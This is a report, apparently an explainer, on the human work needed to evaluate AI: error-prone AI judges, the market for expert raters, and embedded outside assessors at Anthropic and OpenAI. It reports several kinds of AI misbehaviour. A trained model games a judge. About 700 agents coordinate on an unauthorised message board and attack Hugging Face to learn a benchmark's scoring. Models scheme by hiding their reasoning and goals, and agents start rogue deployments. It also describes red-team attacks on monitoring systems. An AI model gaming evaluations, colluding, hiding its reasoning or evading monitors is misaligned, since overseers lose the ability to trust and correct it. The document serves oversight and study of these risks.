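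An AI judge that makes mistakes can still save time when a developer only needs an average, but its mistakes can bias that average. Suppose physicians would reject 20% of a chatbot's answers. A judge that rejects 90% of those bad answers and 10% of the good ones would report a rejection rate of 26%. Scoring a million answers would reduce the random error in that figure but not the bias.

Prediction-powered inference corrects this bias. The judge scores a large set of answers, and physicians grade a small random sample from the same set. The estimate is

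estimate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the sample − physicians' rate on the sample)

In the example, the judge's rate on the sample will be about six points above the physicians', and subtracting six points from 26% gives 20%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this method, prediction-powered inference, with an older one that estimates how often the judge makes each kind of mistake and calculates the true rate from those error rates. The paper shows that prediction-powered inference gives more precise results in large samples.

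The number of human labels required for a margin of three percentage points, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

n = 1.96² × v / 0.03²

where v measures how much each labelled case varies. For a rate near 50%, human verdicts have a v of 0.25, so people working alone must label about 1,067 cases. With the correction, people only have to measure the difference between their verdicts and the judge's. If the judge agrees with them 90% of the time and its mistakes are balanced between the two directions, that difference is zero in nine cases out of ten and v falls to 0.1. People then need to label about 427 cases, which takes 71 hours at ten minutes each instead of 178.

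This assumes the judge scores a very large set. If it scored only 10,000 cases, people would have to label about 478. The saving also depends heavily on how often the judge agrees with people. The tuned version in the table gives a weak judge less influence on the estimate.

| Judge's agreement with people | Labels with the simple correction | Labels with the tuned correction |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 213 | 203 |
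| 90% | 427 | 384 |
| 80% | 854 | 683 |
| 75% | 1,067 | 800 |
| 70% | 1,281 | 896 |

These figures follow from Chen and colleagues' formulas, assuming a rate near 50% and balanced mistakes. When the AI judge agrees with human raters 75% of the time, the simple correction saves no human labels. Below 75%, it requires more human labels than having people do all the grading.

Prediction-powered inference helps little with very rare failures. If a system fails in 0.1% of cases and a judge is right 90% of the time on both good and bad answers, nearly everything the judge flags will be a false alarm. Even the tuned correction would reduce the number of human labels needed by less than 1%. Such a judge is more useful as a monitor that picks cases for people to review.

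### How closely do judges and experts agree?

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compared each model's work with a human expert's, both unlabeled. A comparison took more than an hour on average. The main results used nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, so grading one model took roughly 2,000 hours or more.

OpenAI built an AI judge to make grading cheaper. The judge agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Coin tosses would produce 50% agreement, so the judge exceeded chance by about three-quarters as much as the experts did.

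Those figures leave out 12 tasks that the judge often could not grade or was unlikely to grade reliably, for example because they required internet access or a programming language other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the judge a full substitute for experts and still recommend human comparison.

In HealthBench, agreement between the AI judge and physicians fell in the same 55% to 75% range as agreement between physicians, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. The judge, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709. For one kind of verdict, such as "met", the F1 score is

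F1 = 2 × correct "met" verdicts / (2 × correct "met" verdicts + false "met" verdicts + missed "met" verdicts)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". If answers meet 90% of the criteria, a judge that always chooses "met" is right 90% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.47. *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses macro-F1 for this reason. It also compares two physicians with each other on 50 cases as a human baseline for its judge.

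A judge can match that baseline and still give unreliable verdicts. Two physicians in Hisada and colleagues' study agreed on only 75.6% of 911 verdicts. Neither an AI judge with that level of agreement nor a third physician would reduce the number of labels needed to estimate a rate near 50% under the simple correction. Clearer criteria might help more than a better judge.

### Why a judge may fail on the next model

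*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared an AI judge with three senior physicians on 159 items. The judge would pass if its macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. A smaller sample would have widened the interval and made the second condition easier to meet, whereas in Calderon and colleagues' test, a small sample makes it harder for a judge to pass.

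All 159 answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the comparison is only indirect evidence of how the judge would grade another model, which may write differently and make different mistakes. For example, a judge that had learned to spot invented drug names might miss that the dose of a correct drug is wrong for a patient with kidney disease.

Better models can also be harder to grade. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. In GDPval, agreement was highest for both the judge and the human experts on less capable models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a person's. An agreement rate measured on a weak model may therefore overstate agreement on a stronger successor.

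Judges may also favour models similar to themselves. OpenAI's judge, based on GPT-5, agreed less with human experts when grading capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often prefer their own answers. The judge came closest to the experts' level of agreement when grading other companies' models, though part of the drop on OpenAI models could reflect how hard strong models are to grade. A developer that grades its new model with an older one from the same family should be particularly careful.

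Training a model against the judge can be even worse, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge approves. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, and the judge correctly classifies 90% of both the right and the wrong ones. Training then teaches the model a confident style that gets 60% of its wrong answers past the judge. If half of the model's answers are still wrong and the same judge still accepts 90% of the right ones, the judge's accuracy falls from 90% to 65%. Wen and colleagues saw a similar effect on human raters when they trained models to win predicted human approval.

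Developers can keep one judge for training and another for testing, but this only helps if the two judges make different mistakes. People have to grade some of the new answers to find out whether they do.

### When people need to check again

A calendar is a poor guide to when a judge needs rechecking, because most of these problems arise when something else changes. The following schedule would cover them:

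- Before using a judge in a new field, at least three qualified people grade 50 to 150 answers for the alternative annotator test.
- When a new model arrives, people grade a fresh random sample of its answers. The developer cannot reuse the correction from the previous model, because the judge's bias may have changed.
- When the judge or its instructions change, the developer first runs the new version on answers that people have already graded. This needs no new human work unless the new version does worse or the old answers no longer resemble current ones.
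- When the rubric changes, people grade some answers again under the new criteria.
- During training against a judge, people regularly grade some of the answers that receive its highest scores, since those are where successful tricks should appear. They also grade a random sample to measure the judge's overall accuracy.

A random sample of 100 answers would measure agreement near 90% to within about six points, enough to detect a drop to 65%. It could easily miss a drop to 87%, so a developer that depends on small differences would need a larger sample.

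Suppose a developer has twelve releases a year and uses an AI judge that agrees with people 90% of the time. For each release, people label 427 answers to estimate one rate, and two extra people each grade 100 of those answers so that the developer can repeat the annotator test. That makes 627 verdicts per release and takes about 1,250 hours a year. Without the judge, the same estimates would need 1,067 labels per release and about 2,130 hours a year. The judge therefore saves around 40% of the time, though a weaker judge would save less.

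The saving is far greater in training, where the developer needs a verdict on every answer. In a run with a million verdicts, people could check the judge by grading 100 answers at each of ten points. This would take them about 167 hours, a thousandth of the time needed to grade everything. If a check showed that the judge had become unreliable, the developer would have to pause training while people worked out which verdicts were wrong and corrected the rubric or chose another judge.

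## What do expert raters cost, and are there enough of them?

An AI judge saved the developer in the last example about 880 hours of human grading a year. Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies expert raters to AI developers, paid them an average of $110 an hour in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026). At that rate, those hours would cost about $97,000 a year. A large AI company can easily afford that, but it may struggle to find the right raters when it needs them.

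### From labelling cats to writing rubrics

AI developers mostly hire raters through intermediaries. The clients of one intermediary, Mercor, have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its rival Surge AI supplies the same three companies and Meta, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS. The data firm PitchBook estimates that the industry is worth at least $17 billion (quoted in Gold, 2026, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*).

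The work used to need little expertise. Workers once labelled pictures as cats or dogs, then helped chatbots with high-school mathematics, according to Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI*. Suppliers now recruit many more people with master's degrees and doctorates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

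A computer can check whether a program runs, but not whether a financial analysis is good. Developers therefore pay professionals to write down what good work looks like, as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) explains. The article follows Katya, a former content marketer who joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. They wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of criteria for judging other answers. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

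Experts also grade answers themselves. Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who works with Mercor, asks a model questions based on her own cases and corrects answers that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor's experts use rubrics developed in consultation with others in their field.

In much of this market, experts therefore write tasks and scoring rules that a machine can reuse, as supporters of fixed tests want. But developers buy this material mainly to train models rather than to check them.

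### Advertised rates and typical pay

Job adverts make raters' pay look higher than it is. In September 2026 the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that Surge AI had offered up to $1,000 an hour to partners in venture capital firms. Mercor said it paid about $105 an hour on average, and some of its general tasks, such as reviewing AI search results, paid about $50.

The table compares some of the highest specialist rates with the wider ranges that Mercor advertises. The ranges come from Dagens PS. The highest rates come from EconoTimes for law, Al Bayan for finance, and a Financial Times profile summarised by Ben's Bites for medicine.

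| Field | Highest specialist rate, per hour | Mercor's advertised range, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Law | $400 (civil rights) | $60–150 |
| Medicine | $375 (radiology) | $110–250 |
| Finance | $500 (investment banking, at Surge AI) | $60–180 |

Chemists can earn up to $200 an hour, condensed-matter physicists up to $170 and software engineers up to $120. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* lists maximum rates of $150 for poets and $45 for a video editor.

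There is less information about what people actually receive. Mercor says that most of its contracts with biotechnology scientists have paid $110 to $125 an hour. The median pay reported by 21 physicians on Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation* was $185, but so few volunteers may not be typical. Mercor's overall average was above $85 in late 2025 and $110 a year later, though chief executive Brendan Foody has put it at around $125. All of these figures are far above the industry-wide average of $31 that Mercor calculates for AI trainers from job-site data.

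Unpaid time can reduce these rates. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essayist writing as circe describes a friend who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but reviewing other people's problems, which made up half of his tasks, paid $25. If both kinds of task took equally long, he averaged $37.50. He earned nothing for problems the model solved too quickly.

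### How many experts are working?

The size of a supplier's workforce depends on whether it counts the people who have registered, the people it has ever hired, or the people working in a given week. The investment research firm Sacra reports that Mercor has more than 300,000 people in its talent pool, has hired more than 100,000 to date, and has more than 30,000 active each week.

The largest count of experts is the least useful for estimating capacity. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (November 2026), Foody claimed that Mercor had more than five million experts in its network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Mercor says it pays contractors more than $4 million a day. Split among five million people, $4 million is 80 cents each, so most of them can't be working regularly. Mercor describes its advert for physicians, *Medical Expert (M.D./D.O.)*, as a standing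 listing, open whether or not there is a matching project that week.

Even Mercor's 30,000 active contractors mostly work part-time. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), republished from the New York Times, gives both that number and Mercor's payout of $4 million a day. Together they imply about $133 a day per person, or eight and a half hours a week at $110 an hour. Individual hours vary widely, with some people working 10 hours a week and others 40 or more (Fortune, 2026). If Mercor pays out $4 million every day of the year, it buys about 13 million hours at that rate, equivalent to nearly 9,000 reviewers who each judge for 1,500 hours a year.

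Surge AI has hundreds of thousands of gig workers and more than $1 billion in revenue, according to Dagens PS. Its capacity is much harder to estimate without a figure for how many of those workers are active.

### The price of an expert-graded evaluation

Grading one model for OpenAI's GDPval took roughly 2,000 hours of professionals' time. At $110 an hour, their pay would come to about $220,000. Sacra estimates that contractors receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor's clients pay, so a developer that hired the graders through Mercor might pay between $310,000 and $370,000. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in that much in less than 20 minutes. The estimate leaves out the cost of writing the tasks, and a test staffed entirely by physicians would cost more.

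Bounding a failure rate costs more because the work is repeated for each release. The developer described earlier needed 12,000 hours a year to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% in each of its twelve releases, which would cost about $1.3 million in pay. Ruling out 0.01% would cost about $13 million. Grading a million answers in a single training run would cost about $18 million, which helps explain why developers use AI judges for it.

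The largest developers can afford these sums, but a bill of $300,000 could stop a small non-profit assessor from running the same evaluation. Having the money also doesn't guarantee speed. Melania Poonacha, a paediatrician interviewed by the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, works 50 to 60 hours a week at a hospital and about ten more for Mercor on her days off. Twenty doctors with her schedule would need about ten weeks to supply 2,000 hours.

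### Is there a shortage?

According to Dagens PS, Foody told Fast Company that AI developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. This is a company's claim about its own market, and it helps Mercor attract experts and investors.

It may also overstate what developers need. Matt Fitzpatrick, chief executive of the training company Invisible Technologies, told Fast Company that AI companies often order data from several suppliers and compare the results. If a developer asks three suppliers for 50 biologists each and plans to keep only the best data, the suppliers together count a demand for 150.

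Rising pay gives the claim some support. Mercor's average pay rose by nearly 30% in about a year, from just above $85 to $110, as we would expect if demand grew faster than supply. But part of the rise could reflect a shift towards more specialised work.

If Foody's ratio is right and the 30,000 active contractors are the supply, developers want between 90,000 and 120,000. By Sacra's count, Mercor has more people than that on its books, so any shortage would have to be of suitable people. Osvald Nitski, a product manager at Mercor, said the company sometimes looks for particular individuals because so few people in the world meet the requirements. Fitzpatrick said it was not unusual for a client to want 50 experts in a field such as computational biology overnight and usable data within a week.

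Meanwhile, people with other skills wait for work. Mercor paused Katya's project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. One experienced contractor in the EconoTimes report was still searching several platforms for open projects. Available contractors cannot fill vacancies outside their expertise, so a speech therapist, for example, cannot take a job meant for a condensed-matter physicist.

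Confidentiality narrows the pool further. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour*, a column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), reports that Mercor's contractors work under strict non-disclosure agreements. Experts may also have to keep their main employers' information confidential. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* reports that developers hire former employees of other companies partly because those companies won't hand over data that could help automate their business. Someone still working at such a company would find it harder to take part.

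Conflicts of interest rule out more people. A lawyer who spent six months teaching a model to write contracts may know its weaknesses better than anyone, but if she grades its contracts for a safety review, she is partly grading her own work. A model trained on her criteria may also have learned her blind spots.

### Will better models need fewer experts?

Some evidence suggests that experts can reduce the need for their own work by training models in their field. Carolina Pérez Sands, a speech and language consultant who worked with Mercor, told reporters that a model learned from her corrections and needed her expertise less within weeks. Al Bayan reports that projects in a field tend to shrink once a model has learned enough of it, and that economists expect the need for experts to fall as models improve.

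Problems that models fail also become more expensive to find as models improve. A linguistics expert told The Information, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, that he could write three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 failed, but only one or two that GPT-5 failed. If he worked 20 hours a week at $110 an hour, each task that the model failed would have cost about $630 with o3 and $1,470 with GPT-5. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, and ChatGPT then solves them in half an hour.

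As costs rise, developers might pay more for the few people who can still find failures, or they might decide that another improvement in linguistics isn't worth the money.

Surge AI's chief executive, Edwin Chen, expects demand to last. He argues that as people use AI for more purposes, 80% accuracy will no longer be acceptable, and that models will always need people to steer them. Foody predicts that in ten years most jobs will consist largely of training AI agents. Both men sell expert labour, so their forecasts need independent support.

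The statistics of testing give Chen some support. Ruling out a failure rate of 20% takes 14 error-free cases, compared with 2,995 for 0.1%. A model can therefore need more human checking as people rely on it more, even if it makes fewer mistakes. But Chen gave 99.99999% as an example of the accuracy people might demand, and demonstrating that by random sampling would take about 30 million error-free cases. At ten minutes each and $110 an hour, checking them would cost about $550 million, so developers would have to find another kind of evidence.

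Demand for experts to train models could fall in a field while demand for experts to check them rises. Once a model writes contracts as well as the experts who trained it, the developer has little reason to buy more examples of good contracts. The developer still has to find out whether the next release writes them equally well, and whether it fails in ways nobody taught it to avoid. It is much less certain that developers will pay for as many hours of checking as they now pay for training, because training gives them a better product to sell.

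### Why training work does not supply independent oversight

Expert raters answer the questions the developer chooses to ask, so spending millions on thousands of them may make a developer appear more closely scrutinised than it is. A physician who grades chatbot answers against a rubric sees a small part of a system's behaviour and has no access to the records that would show how the company responded to her concerns.

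A rater may not know which company the work is for. Katya's managers referred only to "the client" and did not tell her what the project was for. A rater in her position who noticed a dangerous pattern could report it to a manager but would have no way of knowing whether anyone acted on it. Non-disclosure agreements could also make it risky to tell outsiders.

The client also decides when the work ends. After a data breach at Mercor, Meta suspended its work with the company indefinitely, El Cronista reports. That suspension was over security, but a supplier that depends on a few large customers has good reason to avoid displeasing them.

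The grades may not be independent of AI. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI, and a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors doing this.

Assessors could still recruit from this workforce for their own evaluations. They would need to set the questions themselves, let experts follow up anything suspicious and keep the right to publish the findings. They would also need to exclude anyone who had recently worked on the model under review. Experts cannot always declare this conflict because many never learn whose model they trained. The supplier could check its records, but many suppliers keep their client lists confidential and would have to agree to disclose conflicts to the assessor.

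## How many people does it take to assess an AI developer?

Assessors can hire expert raters to grade a model's answers, but much of the evidence about a developer is in its training records, its monitoring logs and what its employees know. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside teams see some of that evidence. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI have six people each. Whether six is enough depends on how many claims each team has to check and what the company lets it see.

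### From the Hugging Face attack to embedded teams

In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the benchmark's scoring program worked. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives these figures.

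Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Three people working eight hours a day would have 144 hours in total. Reading 70,000 messages at one a minute would take about 1,170 hours, not counting the time needed to examine what the agents did between messages.

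The investigators therefore left much of the reading to AI agents, although they thought the agents had significantly worse judgement than a human researcher. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The records could also mislead a careful human reader, because about 7% of the transcripts the team examined were spoofed.

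On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. Anthropic pledged to give embedded assessors employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. Apollo will assess OpenAI's four claims about subversion, and Transluce will check the company's own alignment tests. METR will test OpenAI's monitoring and look for misbehaviour in its largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study how models work internally during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

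OpenAI linked the agreements to the document it had signed at the White House. thezvi finds that plausible but points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger promise.

### Where Anthropic's programme stands

Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to them much as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The six still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

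The company is building three levels of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes:

- At the lowest level, assessors carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but assessors can dispute these publicly.
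- At the top level, they have similar publication rights and the access of an employee. METR was the only organisation at this level in October.

Anthropic also has an agreement with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

Anthropic says an outside assessor of frontier models needs expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. SecureBio's arrangement does not yet meet the last condition. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review.

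### Why assess a model before it is finished?

Assessors used to receive a finished or nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), published days before the Hugging Face attack, argues that this may be too late to detect scheming. Scheming here means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding its intentions or abilities.

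In Apollo's account, a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses carefully when to misbehave and its reasoning is so hard to follow that people cannot work out how it would act in other situations. A finished model might meet both conditions when an earlier version did not. For example, a half-trained model might write that it is obeying only to avoid being changed. Further training could remove that sentence without removing the goal behind it. Assessors who tested only the finished model would then find nothing, even if they had unlimited time and the model did not recognise the test.

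Apollo thinks scheming is likely to be much easier to detect during training, but is "very uncertain" about this. Nobody has yet seen the kind of scheming it describes emerge in a real model, so nobody can check a detection method against a known case.

The work Apollo proposes would need different numbers and kinds of people. With the least access, an assessor sends the developer a fixed set of tests to run on several unfinished versions of a model. A small team could write such a set once and send it to every developer. Apollo says it is more useful for assessors to question those versions directly, because they can follow up on what they find.

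Assessors could also inspect the examples, tasks and rewards that shaped the model. If it had learned to scheme, they would want to know whether the cause was one faulty dataset, which would probably be easier to fix, or hundreds of training tasks that had each pushed it slightly in that direction. Finally, they could review the developer's decisions during training. For example, a developer that notices alarming reasoning might add examples of more pleasant reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it repeatedly could teach the model to hide its reasoning. A test of the model's answers would not show how many times the developer had done it.

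Evaluators who assess a model during training also get more time than the four days SecureBio had, because they can work alongside the developer without delaying the release.

METR proposes assessing the whole company at regular intervals, since developers use models internally before releasing them. It tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Its staff used six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and confidential information from the companies. They concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), broad evidence and deep access allowed it to state the second conclusion without the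 caveats it had needed in earlier projects.

### How much work each assessment involved

The table estimates the hours available to five teams, assuming everyone worked full time, with eight-hour days and 40-hour weeks. Bodkin and colleagues proposed the comprehension audit in October 2026 and estimated that a pilot would take about 1,000 hours.

| Assessment | People and time | Approximate hours |
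|---|---|---|
| METR's test of monitoring at Anthropic | 1 person, three weeks | 120 |
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | 3 people, six days on site | 144 |
| METR and Redwood's test of monitoring at OpenAI | 2 people, three weeks | 240 |
| Comprehension audit (proposed pilot) | 2 people | 1,000 |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI (planned) | 6 people, four months | 4,000 |

The smallest team was a single METR employee, who spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR (2026) reports that this uncovered several new weaknesses, though none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The employee also gave Anthropic recorded attacks and a small set of test cases, which it can reuse to improve its monitoring. The full findings ran to 26 pages, but only some METR staff could see them,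 and only in redacted form.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and did not let its devices leave the premises. They found several new weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its agents, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

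Their findings describe the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding the system while they worked, so part of the assessment may have been out of date when they finished. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to another assessment of its monitoring by METR.

The three Hugging Face investigators had less time than this and a more open-ended job. They reconstructed much of what the agents did, but OpenAI limited them to seven questions about activity between 7 and 13 July. They also could not experiment on the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. These limits kept them from establishing whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

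The two auditors proposed by Bodkin and colleagues would have about four times as many hours as the METR and Redwood team. They would examine whether a developer's staff understand the research that AI does for them. A good result would make the staff's approval of that research more credible, but auditors would still need other evidence that the resulting models were safe. Because the audit is only a proposal, its 1,000 hours are less certain than the time METR has already spent.

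Apollo's team has far more time than the others in the table, but it also has to establish more. It plans to publish one report on what training rewarded and another on testing, internal use and detection. Both will list the questions the team couldn't assess.

### How many assessors would be enough?

Apollo plans to spend 24 person-months on four claims about OpenAI, or six person-months per claim. At that rate, checking the same four claims twice a year at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would take 192 person-months a year, or 16 full-time people. Checking twenty claims would take 80 people, and having two organisations check every claim separately would double that to 160.

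These are small numbers compared with the market for expert raters. 160 assessors would be less than 2% of the nearly 9,000 full-time-equivalent reviewers that Mercor's payments would cover. But few raters have investigated how a frontier model was trained, and assessors can't gain that experience without access to a training run. Apollo calls this a chicken-and-egg problem and suggests starting with old training runs, whose details are less valuable to competitors.

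The estimate also assumes that six person-months are enough for each claim, but nobody yet knows whether they are. One of Apollo's claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If each session takes ten minutes to review, ruling out an attempt rate of 0.1% from a random sample would take 500 hours, an eighth of the team's total time. Ruling out a rate of one attempt in 100,000 sessions would take about 50,000 hours, more than 12 times what the team has. The team will therefore have to depend heavily on monitors, including some that it must also assess.

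In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says of METR's arrangement with Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. In his experience, auditors of large computer systems find real problems in the areas they reach and leave the rest unexamined. He wants the number of embedded assessors to grow as models become more capable.

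Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Krell thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks have teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of examined procedures. Unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who assesses them. Adding staff would not change that, though laws requiring audits could.

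An outside team can save time by checking the developer's own safety work instead of repeating it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says outside assessments complement internal processes but do not replace them, since employees know their systems far better. Checking works best when the developer has already looked for the problem. Apollo argues that developers have good commercial reasons to look for faults that make a model less useful, but fewer reasons to look for scheming that customers never notice. Outside assessors would have to do more of the search for scheming themselves.

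### Who pays for the work?

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That would cover 80 assessors for about three years if each cost $300,000 a year. METR could not spend all of the money on assessing companies, because it also has to pay for research and technical infrastructure.

People's time may be a small part of the cost of an assessment. The Hugging Face investigators estimated that their AI analysis used about $400,000 worth of tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) at list prices. Their 144 hours on site would have cost about $16,000 at Mercor's average rate of $110 an hour. OpenAI provided the tokens, which made the investigation affordable but meant that the investigators relied on the company they were examining.

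METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. But AI companies give it access and tokens, which it also uses for its research and engineering, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company that disliked METR's findings could therefore make METR's other work harder by withdrawing this support.

Some of the newer assessors have closer commercial ties to AI developers. Accenture, for example, helps businesses and governments adopt AI. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture and Anthropic expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding capacity for embedded assessment. This could pay for many more assessors than METR's donations, but a consultancy that sells AI services may find it harder to criticise the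 companies that make the models. Accenture will also assess other developers, so it would not depend entirely on Anthropic for this work.

OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. thezvi thinks Goodfire's current work looks much like a contract to improve OpenAI's models. That work may make the models safer, but a team that writes mainly for the developer's researchers is less useful to outsiders who want an independent assessment.

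### The dispute over access and publication

The companies have serious reasons for limiting access. An assessor who learns how a competitor trains its models will still know it in their next job. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from ideas that someone can pass on in a few sentences. Developers can protect bulk data by keeping it on their own computers, but they have to rely mostly on confidentiality agreements to protect ideas. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

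Critics accept that some secrecy is necessary but object to how much control the companies keep. At OpenAI, Apollo's team may speak freely only to pre-approved employees. If anyone else contacts the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

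This protects readers from rumours and misunderstandings, but it could discourage employees from reporting a problem. A worried engineer who is not on the approved list would have to accept that OpenAI might learn of the conversation beforehand.

METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement. METR had asked for about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions would have. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within the single training run that OpenAI selected.

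Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He argued that embedded assessment works only if assessors have an employee's access, rather than being hired for a specific job.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it hopes to help establish them. It also said it has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally, Boise State Public Radio reported. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said they would have deep access to the tools and models most relevant to important safety claims. That access is a reasonable way to test known concerns, but it is less suited to finding problems that nobody at OpenAI has thought to look for.

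Publication terms vary even for the same assessor. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood to publish only a broad summary of their summer exercise, and could redact sensitive information without the two organisations disclosing the redactions. At Anthropic, METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Apollo's later agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

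### When would more people help?

Even with the right to criticise redactions, outsiders have little to check if a company removes enough. In a separate project, METR spent about 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

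Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He defended the decision in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to move faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

Readers would not have seen any more of that evidence if METR's team had been twice as large. A larger team might have narrowed the estimate slightly, but METR says that its researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to interpret the data. A larger Hugging Face team could have read more transcripts but could not have experimented on the encrypted model.

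More people help when a company has provided evidence that nobody has had time to examine. With ten people instead of three, the Hugging Face investigation would have had 480 person-hours on site instead of 144. The team still could not have read every message, but it could have checked far more of the AI agents' summaries against the original transcripts.

A second team could also make redacted findings easier to trust. If another organisation saw the same confidential evidence as METR and reached its own conclusion before reading METR's, the public could compare two judgements without Anthropic having to publish its methods. The second team would need to be free to disagree publicly, and the check would be weaker if both teams relied on the same AI system to read the evidence.

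## How is a fixed test validated, and how long does it stay valid?

Outsiders can check a score on a fixed test more easily than METR's heavily redacted findings on Anthropic's progress, because anyone with the questions and access to the model can rerun the test and compare the results.

### The case for fixed tests

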